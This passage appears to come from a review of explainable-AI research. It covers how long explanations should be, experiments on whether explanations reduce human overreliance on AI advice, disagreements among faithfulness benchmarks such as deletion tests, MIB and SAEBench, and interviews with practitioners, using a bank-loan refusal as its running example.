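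In the bank example, the thresholds are the equivalent of a connecting rule. "We refused the loan because you earn £30,000 and owe £12,000" is shorter than an explanation that also gives the limits of £45,000 for income and £10,000 for debt, but it leaves the customer to guess how the facts led to the refusal. Most adults don't also need to be told that £30,000 is less than £45,000.

### Different readers

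The value of a detail also depends on what the reader already knows. Blom and colleagues repeated their study with five people from a defence background. They too preferred the longer explanations and disliked repetition, and most used the connecting rules mainly to confirm what they already believed. One pointed out that the technical definition of illegal fishing doesn't require any fish, so the rule was essential even for someone who knew the field. Five people are too few for a statistical comparison, but the example shows why designers can't safely assume that experts need less detail of every kind.

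Woodcock and colleagues tested the role of prior knowledge in an experiment with 750 people. Participants watched a chatbot diagnose either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less familiar disease. The chatbot gave no explanation or one of three kinds, including a counterfactual. The type of explanation made no detectable difference to trust for migraine (p = 0.65) and a marginal difference for temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). The second result is weaker than implied by the paper's conclusion that explanation types produce "significantly different levels of trust" when people need more information.

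The disease itself had a clearer effect, even among people who got no explanation. This suggests that people who seem to be responding to an explanation are partly responding to its subject. Trust is also a poor substitute for understanding, so designers can't use the experiment to decide how much to write about either disease.

Woodcock and colleagues also point out that many participants in the psychological studies were students or had passed a literacy screening, while roughly one in seven people in the UK would struggle to read a medicine label. Some of those people will be among the applicants a bank refuses. An extra line that a psychology student reads in one second could stop them from finishing the explanation.

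Many studies also draw their participants from a small part of the world. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 studies in which people evaluated explanations of AI decisions. Almost half (99) did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 tested only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. Nine tested only people from elsewhere, and 11 had mixed samples.

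Despite these narrow samples, 75 of the 107 studies drew conclusions about "users" or "people" in general, and 63 of those 75 had only Western samples. In nearly 94% of all the studies, the researchers gave no sign of having considered that culture might affect their results. Peters and Carman searched in July 2022 and included only papers in English, so they will have missed newer studies and those published in other languages, such as Chinese.

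A narrow sample is a problem only if the untested people would respond differently. Peters and Carman found no experiments that directly compared how cultures respond to the kinds of AI explanation they discuss, so their case that responses would differ rests on psychology research. In a study they cite by Klein and colleagues, Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of situations with no clear cause, while Americans preferred simpler ones. In another, Koreans wanted more information than Americans did about the context of someone's behaviour.

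The Malaysian result reverses the preference for short explanations. If this also holds for explanations of models, neither short nor long explanations are universally more satisfying. But the result only concerns what people like. It is not evidence that Malaysians read a ten-line decision set faster than a three-line one, or that Americans understand a system better when the explanation leaves out half of it.

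### How short an explanation should be

These results are all compatible with the rule that, for a given reader and task, an explanation should leave out anything that the reader has to work through and that doesn't improve their answers. None of them supports a maximum number of lines, or even the broader rule that the shorter of two explanations is better. Unlike the advice to "be concise", the narrower rule can be tested by removing a line, asking people from the intended audience the questions they will really face, and putting the line back if they do worse.

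The test would probably remove repeated facts and obvious comparisons. It would keep the thresholds that connect a customer's details to the decision, and a warning about an unusual case even though it makes the explanation longer. Material that readers can skip, such as tree branches that don't apply to them, takes less effort and matters less. The test has to exclude satisfaction because people sometimes like details that don't help them, and their taste for detail seems to vary between countries.

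The rule could still fail for two reasons. It assumes that unnecessary reading burdens every audience, but the evidence for that comes mostly from Western participants. It also depends on asking the right questions. Our customer has never missed a payment, so the bank could delete its rule about missed payments from the explanation and the customer would still know exactly what to change before reapplying. But if the bank also asked what might get the next application refused, the customer would need to see that rule.

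## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

A loan officer who sees a model's recommendation has to decide whether to accept it, and rarely has to predict what it will be. Much of the evidence for simple explanations, however, comes from people who were working through rules or predicting outputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could get better at predicting a model without getting better at using it. Experiments on decisions suggest a different design rule, that explanations should make the model's answer easy to check.

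### One set of explanations, two tasks

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same explanations on both kinds of task. Participants saw 24 photos of meals, and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each plate. The explanation was either four photos of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients the AI recognised.

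In one experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task, and they give Lage and colleagues' experiment as another example. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no help. The two tasks gave different answers about which explanation was better:

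| | Predicting the AI | Making the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred explanation | Examples (62% of people) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| More trusted explanation | Examples (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| Accuracy when the AI made a mistake | 40% with examples, 41% with lists | 63% with examples, 48% with lists |

On the real task, people liked the lists better but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. The question had only two answers, so anyone who answered wrongly after a wrong recommendation had accepted it. People made this error, called overreliance, 52% of the time with lists and 37% of the time with examples. A designer who ran only the proxy task would have concluded that people like examples and that both forms work equally well.

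Explanations improved decisions overall. People were right 46% of the time without help, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. But someone who always copied the AI would have been right 75% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference between the tasks comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI, but they can make a decision without reading it. If the lists took more thought, people may have skipped them and deferred to the AI. People in the proxy task did rate the lists as more demanding than the examples, but only slightly (2.94 versus 2.79 on a five-point scale). In a small follow-up consistent with this idea, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention. But most of the 11 were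 graduate students, who may have had different tastes from the earlier participants.

AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment on matching conference papers to reviewers. Most people who saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods thought the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions.

The finding that extra lines and concepts slow readers down still holds. But reading time measures the effort an explanation takes, and designers also need to know whether people will make that effort and what they gain from it.

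### Two domains and three aims

Recommendations about meals are only one kind of decision. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared explanations in two domains against three aims:

- **Understanding:** people should learn how the model works.
- **Recognising uncertainty:** people should notice when the model is unsure.
- **Calibrated trust:** people should rely on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong.

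In one domain, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. For each of 32 cases, participants made a first prediction, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, and others saw one of four kinds: a feature attribution, the importance of each input to the model, similar past cases, or a counterfactual.

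The effects differed greatly between the domains. According to *Are Explanations Helpful?*, many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims on the forest task. On the reoffending task, feature attributions achieved more of the aims than the other types. Even there, counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust, which depends on telling good advice from bad, although they resemble the contrastive explanations that people give each other. Wang and Yin later added models of different complexity in *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), and attributions still did better on the familiar task, even when the model was complex.

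Wang and Yin chose these domains because people feel they know more about one than the other. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover. Knowledge probably matters because someone who learns that a model counted altitude heavily can object only if they know how altitude affects trees. The bank's loan officer could likewise spot an odd reason that most customers wouldn't recognize as odd.

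But feeling informed about crime doesn't make someone a good judge of who will reoffend, and the crime and forest domains also differ in their data, models and stakes. A better test of the effect of knowledge would teach half of the participants about forests and give everyone the same cases. Until somebody does that, it is safest to assume that a result about an explanation type in one domain may not hold in another.

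### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) build on the idea that people avoid explanations that take too much effort to use, and treat overreliance as a choice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and tends to choose the option that offers the most benefit for the effort. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes checking attractive enough that people choose it over accepting the answer.

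Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this in words, but a simple version is easy to write down. Let B be the value of a right answer, D the cost of doing the whole task, c the cost of checking the explanation and a the model's accuracy, with costs and benefits all in minutes of effort. The three options are then worth:

- **Accept:** aB
- **Do the task alone:** B − D
- **Check:** B − c − (1 − a)D

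The last term accounts for people who find a mistake and then have to do the task themselves. The formulas assume that checking and working alone both lead to the right answer.

Suppose the bank's model reads an applicant's statements and reports a missed payment. Such reports are right 80% of the time. Reading the statements takes the loan officer 10 minutes, and a right answer is worth 30 minutes of effort. One explanation points to the relevant entry and takes one minute to check, while another describes the model's reasoning at length and takes nine.

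| Situation | Accept | Do it alone | Check | Best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 24 | 20 | – | Accept |
| One-minute explanation | 24 | 20 | 27 | Check |
| Nine-minute explanation | 24 | 20 | 19 | Accept |
| Short file (2 minutes), no explanation | 24 | 28 | – | Do it alone |
| Right answer worth twice as much, no explanation | 48 | 50 | – | Do it alone |

The nine-minute explanation doesn't help, even though checking it takes less time than reading the statements. Checking is better than accepting the model's answer only if c is less than (1 − a)(B − D), which here is 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes. If the model is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to one minute. If this version of the account is right, explanations have to become quicker to check as models improve, because each check is less likely to find an error.

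Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people, who had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. The main explanation was a line showing the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

The line reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in the smallest (10 by 10), where people could easily find the exit themselves. It also didn't reduce overreliance in medium-sized mazes, though the researchers had expected it to. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", led to more overreliance than the line and did no better than no explanation. Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance.

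In an exploratory study, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and software that can detect an illegal move could withdraw its suggestion instead. The result is more useful as evidence about people, because participants did not accept answers they could plainly see were wrong.

A weakness of the account is that any failed explanation could be excused as taking too much effort to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain some earlier failures this way, after the fact. To guard against this, they separately measured how much people valued explanations in their last study. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits, and the lower offer changed after each choice. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation in medium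 mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a line than for written directions. These results mostly agree with the other studies, although the line had not measurably reduced overreliance in the medium mazes where people valued it more.

The larger problem is that mazes are unusually easy to check. A line that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. As Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, many explanations, including SHAP scores, don't necessarily show whether a prediction is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) says in its subtitle that explanations across the wider field "rarely enable complementary performance", meaning a person and an AI together doing better than either alone.

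### Average effects and what might explain the variation

Individual experiments on whether explanations help have had conflicting results. Explanations made decisions worse in the reviewer-matching experiment that AIhub describes, but *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* found that lay people interpreted radiology reports more accurately with explanations. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a better idea of the usual effect.

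Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies in which people classified cases, and left out any where they only predicted the model's output. The differences below are in standard deviations, and I² is the share of the variation between results that goes beyond sampling error:

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval | I² |
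| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice with explanations, against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| Advice with explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

Only the second row isolates the effect of explanations, and that effect, 0.09, is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explanations would outscore a random person without them about 52.5% of the time. The true effect may be even smaller, because the difference was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, and a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance.

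Half of the variation in the second row goes beyond sampling error, which counts against a rule such as "always add an explanation". Most of that variation came from five of the 68 results. When Haag removed them, I² fell to 15% and the average hardly changed. The drop is partly circular, because Haag chose the five for being far from the model's predictions. Still, it suggests that explanations usually change accuracy very little and make a large difference in a few settings.

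A general rule could still hold if some condition, or moderator, accounted for those settings. The type of explanation doesn't seem to be that moderator. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences were well within what chance would produce. Haag suggests that the fit between the task and the presentation matters more, but did not measure it. Another plausible moderator is how much effort checking takes.

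In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) propose outcome feedback, or telling people the right answer after each case. They reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, comparing people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, it did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

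Feedback could help because people learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. But only 24 results combined feedback with explanations, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the apparent benefit. Feedback would also be hard to provide in lending, because a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

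The effect of an explanation may also depend on who reads it. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced overreliance among people with a low "need for cognition" (a liking for demanding thought) but increased it among people with a high need for cognition. If this reversal holds up, it is a more serious problem for a general rule than a small average effect, because the same explanation would help some loan officers and mislead others. Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for a similar interaction in their largest mazes and didn't find one.

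The evidence from doctors is also mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in very accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, as designers intend. But clinicians also need to judge each recommendation when deciding about a patient, and they often could not tell which ones were wrong. Explanations occasionally made them more likely to accept incorrect recommendations.

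### Reasons written by language models

Most of this research predates systems that can write a fluent justification for almost any answer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on people working with generative AI and extract their results, which they then pooled. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In studies that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. These figures are close to the gain of 0.64 and the loss of 0.23 that the same researchers found in 2024 for mostly older kinds of AI.

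Vaccaro and colleagues found that working with an AI improved people's performance over working alone by more in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is more encouraging than Haag's result, but Haag compared the same kind of advice with and without explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that may also have differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. They also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. They describe the finding as exploratory and call for controlled experiments. Heterogeneity was high (I² was about 93%), so the average is a poor guide to any particular use.

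An experiment could settle whether explanations improve decisions by giving all participants the same answers from a language model, showing written reasons to only half of the participants, and reporting the results for wrong answers separately. If the model is usually right, reasons that make people agree with it more often would raise accuracy even if nobody checked anything. An overall gain in accuracy therefore can't show whether the explanations were useful or merely persuasive.

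Written reasons can also help people check a model's answer even when they don't reflect how the model reached it. Barbiero and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's predictions depended little on its written reasoning, which would be a serious problem for a developer who wants to know how the model works. But if a language model's output lists a missed payment on 3 March and gives the page number, the loan officer can confirm it whether or not that entry led to the model's answer. Three paragraphs about the applicant's "overall financial profile" would take longer to read and give the officer nothing specific to check.

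### Easy to check or easy to follow

The same explanation sometimes makes both the answer easy to check and the model easy to follow. In a maze, for example, people check the exit by tracing the AI's route. With the bank's three lending rules, an officer can follow every step and confirm that the model applied the rules correctly, but still not know whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. The officer can use the missed payment to check the answer without knowing how the model found it.

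Where the two rules differ, the experiments on decisions support checking. Seeing a simple two-input model did not help people correct its overestimates of apartment prices, but a warning about the unusual rooms did. In the food experiment, the examples sometimes exposed the AI's mistake, as when it matched a plate of churros and chocolate to photos of sweet potato fries. Designers can also measure checking by timing how long people take to verify an answer, comparing that with the time needed to do the task alone, and counting how many wrong answers people still accept.

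The rule applies only to people deciding whether to accept a recommendation. It doesn't cover a customer who was refused and wants to know what to change, or a developer who needs to repair the model. The most direct evidence for it comes from online participants who solved mazes with perfect explanations and had little at stake.

How much an explanation helps someone check an answer also depends on the answer. A single entry in a payment record can prove that an applicant missed a payment, but proving that they never missed one requires checking the whole record. When a model predicts repayment or reoffending, nobody can check the answer at the time of the decision. An explanation can at most make it easy to check what the prediction is based on, such as whether the income figure is correct and whether the applicant resembles the people the model learned from. Even if an officer confirms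 all of this, the prediction remains uncertain.

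## Benchmarks that score explanations without human participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, while software can score thousands of explanations overnight. But different software tests often rank different explanation methods highest, even though most of them measure faithfulness, which seems the easiest property to standardize because it doesn't vary from reader to reader.

### Removing inputs and watching the output

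If an explanation correctly identifies the inputs that mattered, changing those inputs should change the output a lot. A deletion test replaces inputs one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records how quickly the model's score for its original output falls. An insertion test starts with an empty case, puts the inputs back in the same order and records how quickly the score rises.

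Most models need a value for every input, so the test has to put something in place of the one it removes. Suppose a simple linear model gave our customer the score of 0.20:

score = 0.20 + 0.01 × income − 0.025 × other debts − 0.05 × missed payments

Income and debts are in thousands of pounds. One explanation ranks income as the main reason for the refusal, and another ranks debts first. The test replaces each explanation's top input, and the explanation whose top input raises the score more when replaced wins, because a higher score means less support for refusing.

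| Replacement value | Score after replacing income | Score after replacing debts | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean applicant (£55,000 income, £4,000 debts) | 0.45 | 0.40 | Income first |
| Median applicant (£40,000 income, £2,000 debts) | 0.30 | 0.45 | Debts first |
| Zero | −0.10 | 0.50 | Debts first |

Switching from the mean to the median reverses the result, although the model, the customer and the explanations stay the same. Neither result is a mistake. Measured by the effect on the score, the customer falls short of the mean applicant more on income, and of the median applicant more on debts. Zero is a worse choice because it creates an applicant with no income, whom the bank may never have seen and whose score is below the bottom of the scale.

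The same thing happens with large networks. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. Insertion rankings were more stable, but most of the insertion score came from images unlike the model's training data. No existing replacement it tested both removed the information and left a realistic image, though a new one introduced in the paper came closer.

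They also proved that, even for linear models, methods such as Integrated Gradients score better with zeros, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad score better with random noise, the same split Han and colleagues had found.

Tests can also differ in what they ask. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three scores, where s is the model's support for its output:

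- **Comprehensiveness:** s(all inputs) − s(all except the selected inputs). A large drop is good.
- **Sufficiency:** s(all inputs) − s(only the selected inputs). A small drop is good.
- **Infidelity:** the average of (predicted change − actual change)² when the inputs change. A small value is good.

A hypothetical loan applicant has a low income, high debts and a missed payment, any of which the bank's three rules might detect. The explanation "You missed a payment" gets a perfect score for sufficiency because that fact alone leads to a refusal. It gets zero for comprehensiveness because the income and debt rule would still refuse the loan without the missed payment. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

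They conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement with parts left unspecified: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons test that claim, and how to combine the results. This fits the loan example, where a tester knows to use the mean if the explanation is "Your income is low compared with the average applicant's", but not if it is "income was the main reason". When Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons in refusal notices, the setting justified some of the choices left open by the faithfulness requirement, but not all.

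### When explanation methods disagree

Developers often encounter this problem when two explanations of the same prediction conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores were not comparable across methods. They looked instead at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the output up or down.

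Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

If one method lists income, debts and postcode, and another lists income, payment record and debts, their feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only inputs in the same position, so it is 1/3. The other measures account for signs or compare the order of a chosen set of inputs.

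The researchers applied six methods to four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For a network that predicted the risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that inputs one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Feature agreement was higher for this network, partly because any two top-five lists drawn from seven inputs must share at least three. For images, LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

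On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by its input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Picard and colleagues separated the same two groups in their proof, so some of the disagreement is probably because the methods measure different things, not because one of them is faulty.

Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. When asked which one they would rely on, participants often cited a method's theory or publication date (33%) or said one explanation better matched their intuition (32%). Relying on intuition is risky when the aim is to find faults. If the bank's network relied on postcode, a developer who expected it to use income could think the explanation that revealed this was wrong.

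Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Half used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, 36% had no way to resolve the conflict, and 14% suggested measuring faithfulness. The 86% that the paper describes as lacking a principled approach is therefore 12 people. The result is still consistent with Moshkovitz and colleagues' later finding that most practitioners choose methods for convenience or popularity.

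Another response is to train the model so that explanation methods agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does. That could make the explanations less confusing for developers, but agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, because two methods can make the same mistake.

### What the test suites count as true

Researchers have built standard test suites to replace these personal rules. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) combines datasets, trained models and metrics for attributions with public rankings. Quantus, another popular package, has over 30 metrics but no datasets of its own, according to *XAI-Units* (2025).

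Other suites test methods for studying the inside of a neural network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the network's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, ideally with one feature per concept. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a task. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods for finding circuits and for locating single concepts.

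| Suite | What it scores | What counts as ground truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenXAI | Faithfulness, stability and fairness of attributions | Artificial data in which the important inputs are known |
| Quantus | Attributions, on properties such as faithfulness, robustness and complexity | Usually nothing; some tests use objects marked in pictures |
| SAEBench | Sparse autoencoders, on eight measures | Nothing for the network's own features; labelled concepts for some tests |
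| MIB | Methods for finding circuits and concepts | One model trained to contain a known circuit; otherwise, the effects of changing the network's internal signals |

Knowing which inputs generated the data doesn't establish which inputs a model uses. Suppose a researcher generates loan decisions from income alone, but postcode tracks income closely. A model trained on these decisions could be accurate while using only postcode. A faithful explanation would then name postcode and would be scored as wrong. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by making the inputs independent, which guarantees that any accurate model uses the intended ones. But inputs in real loan records are correlated, and in *The Attribution Impossibility*, correlation is what prevents rankings from being faithful, stable and complete.

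*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes localization metrics, which check whether an attribution falls inside the marked outline of an object in an image. These metrics can also penalise faithful explanations. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, an explanation that correctly highlights the water will get a low score. *XAI-Units* tests attribution methods on models whose behaviour the researchers control, which is safer because they can tell whether the method or the model caused a bad result.

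### Whether the rankings agree

Earlier work found weak correlations between faithfulness metrics. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study in which the method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another, and recommends reporting several metrics and how they disagree.

Newer results are somewhat better. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, October 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on 17 metrics and eight datasets of documents such as forms. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately to strongly, though infidelity and monotonicity were unreliable. Occlusion scored as the most faithful method overall. But many faithfulness tests, like occlusion, replace inputs and measure the effect, so occlusion may have an advantage because it resembles the tests. The metrics may also agree partly because they share this procedure. *For Those Who Believe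 in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises attributions directly for the insertion and deletion tests, which makes a high score on those tests weaker evidence of anything else.

Measures used to rank sparse autoencoders agree less when the autoencoders are similar. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, which Chanin had helped to develop. The measures' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different autoencoders but only 0.08 for similar ones. Researchers usually need to compare similar ones, because progress comes from small changes in design.

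Chanin also tested some of the measures on an artificial model with 16,384 known features. One measure, which checks whether removing a few features removes an unwanted association, ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping it, along with another that got worse as training continued. The most reliable measure, which tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a labelled concept, still did not distinguish well between variants of the same design.

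Circuits raise the question of what a good score would mean. MIB defines the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is how strongly the model favours the correct answer and ∅ is the network with every component's signal replaced. If the full network favours the correct answer by 4, the emptied network by 0 and the circuit by 3, then f = 0.75. A circuit that leaves out components that were holding the network back might favour the answer by 6, giving f = 1.5. It performs better than the network but describes it less accurately. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, one that rewards a high f and one that rewards an f close to 1, each taken over many circuit sizes.

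Different methods lead on performance and on closeness to the network. In a 2025 competition based on MIB, a combination of four methods did best on performance, while a method that filtered out unstable connections did especially well on closeness (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). A good closeness score also doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right circuit. In Mueller and colleagues' original tests, replacing connections one at a time gave the best closeness score on GPT-2, an older language model, but on the model with a known circuit it did worse than random selection (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). Mueller and colleagues suggest that this slow method may have scored poorly because it was run on fewer examples.

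*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the better of two equal-sized circuits gets the better faithfulness score. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits found by four automatic methods, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well did better on a standard score. For circuits that compare years, the error rate again depended on the replacement signals. The worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs when the signals came from another prompt, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. These pairs were made by editing a known circuit, so a poor search method didn't cause the errors.

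The comparison isn't completely independent, because Geng and colleagues also replaced signals when measuring how well each circuit reproduced the answers. But restoring some of the network's original signals corrected 96 of 100 cases selected because the error persisted, which supports their view that the replacements disturb the circuits under test.

These suites can expose bad methods or metrics, but they are much less useful for choosing between two good methods, which is what people usually want from a ranking.

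### A proposal with five tiers

In November 2026, Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, proposed grading methods on several kinds of evidence instead of one score. Their framework, TRUST, has five tiers:

1. The model is accurate, and the explanation is faithful and relevant to a particular task and audience.
2. Independent experts can review the explanations efficiently, ideally without knowing which ones are deliberate fakes.
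3. Explanations are stable, and different stakeholders understand them in the same way.
4. The method works across many datasets and tasks.
5. The explanations lead to new predictions or actions that later experiments confirm.

The third tier is unusual because it evaluates shared understanding. It requires similar explanations for similar cases, representative examples, and wording that means the same thing to different professions. "Bias", for instance, may suggest systematic error to a statistician and discrimination to a regulator.

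So far, TRUST is a proposal that Sanchez and Yu have illustrated by grading four methods, all of which Yu had helped to develop, using their own judgement. They rated only iterative random forests "robust" on the third tier. This method finds interactions between inputs such as genes, and its development had inspired the framework. They justified the grade by the method's stable results and its logical rules, which they consider unambiguous to biologists. They address only that one profession and report no experiment comparing what different stakeholders understood.

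The evidence for the fifth tier is stronger. Laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions the method had suggested for a heart disease. This is good evidence that the method can find real biology, but it doesn't show that doctors and patients would interpret an explanation the same way.

A bank could test the third tier fairly easily by giving applicants, loan officers and regulators the same explanation of a loan refusal and asking each group which changes would reverse it. Their answers would have to match the model's output as well as each other, since all three groups could share the same misunderstanding.

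### Faithfulness and understanding need different measures

A common measure of faithfulness still looks possible if it specifies the claim under test, the replacement values and how to combine the results. It could identify explanations that misdescribe the model, even ones that everyone likes. However, a deletion score doesn't measure whether people can understand an explanation, so a bank's attribution would get the same score if it were printed in a language the customer can't read.

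Some suites include substitutes for a human reader. Quantus has complexity metrics, and in SAEBench a language model describes a feature and then predicts which passages will activate it. Karvonen and colleagues count the accuracy of these predictions as interpretability. This resembles a test of simulatability, but a language model can work through descriptions that a loan applicant would find tedious. Chanin also could not check this measure, among others, against known features, because the artificial model contained no language. Before using such a score as a substitute for human understanding, researchers would have to show that the descriptions that help the language model also help people make the same predictions.

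## What users ask for, and the principles drawn from it

Other researchers start with users rather than benchmarks. They ask what users want from explanations and turn the answers into design principles. This work had produced hundreds of principles by late 2023. Most of the papers present their principles as general, but that is not evidence that the principles work outside the field they came from.

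### What practitioners say they need

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience of explaining models that process text. The paper's table of participants lists ten from industry and five from universities, although its limitations section gives nine and six. The researchers had approached 94 people, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

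Seven of the 15 interviewees said that "explainability" and "interpretability" mean the same thing. But ten described explainability as explaining a model's output, and ten described interpretability as understanding its inner workings, so some of the seven probably distinguished between the terms too. People in industry used the terms more consistently than academics did. Most interviewees wanted common definitions.

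They also broadly agreed that a useful explanation should be faithful to the model, easy to understand and helpful for finding faults. All of them had used SHAP or LIME, but 11 said the methods they used did not meet their goals.

The interviewees wanted shared definitions, measures and documents. Some asked for standard benchmarks and a precise list of what regulations require, and some also wanted explanations tailored to each group of users. These requests are compatible, because a bank could apply the same test of faithfulness to explanations for developers and for customers.

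An older study, *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), found a similar mixture. It drew on interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM, nearly all working on different products. The researchers had prepared a bank of nine types of question that a user might ask, such as why the system gave this output, what would happen if an input changed, and how accurate the system is. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them fit one of the nine types. Another 22 were too specific to one product to count, such as a request to summarize an article. The bank therefore covered 84% of the remaining 148 questions.

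This is some evidence that people ask the same kinds of question about very different systems, but which kinds matter most depends on why the person wants to know, how far they have got with the product, what data it uses, what decision they face and what they already know. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries, and its users needed the reason for a delay because it determined what they did next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem.

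The designers asked for general principles and for help identifying the needs of particular users. In *Gamut*, a study that gave data scientists an interactive tool for exploring models, participants tailored their explanations to the audience and had to balance simplicity against completeness. The study concluded that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept".

### Asking people and watching them

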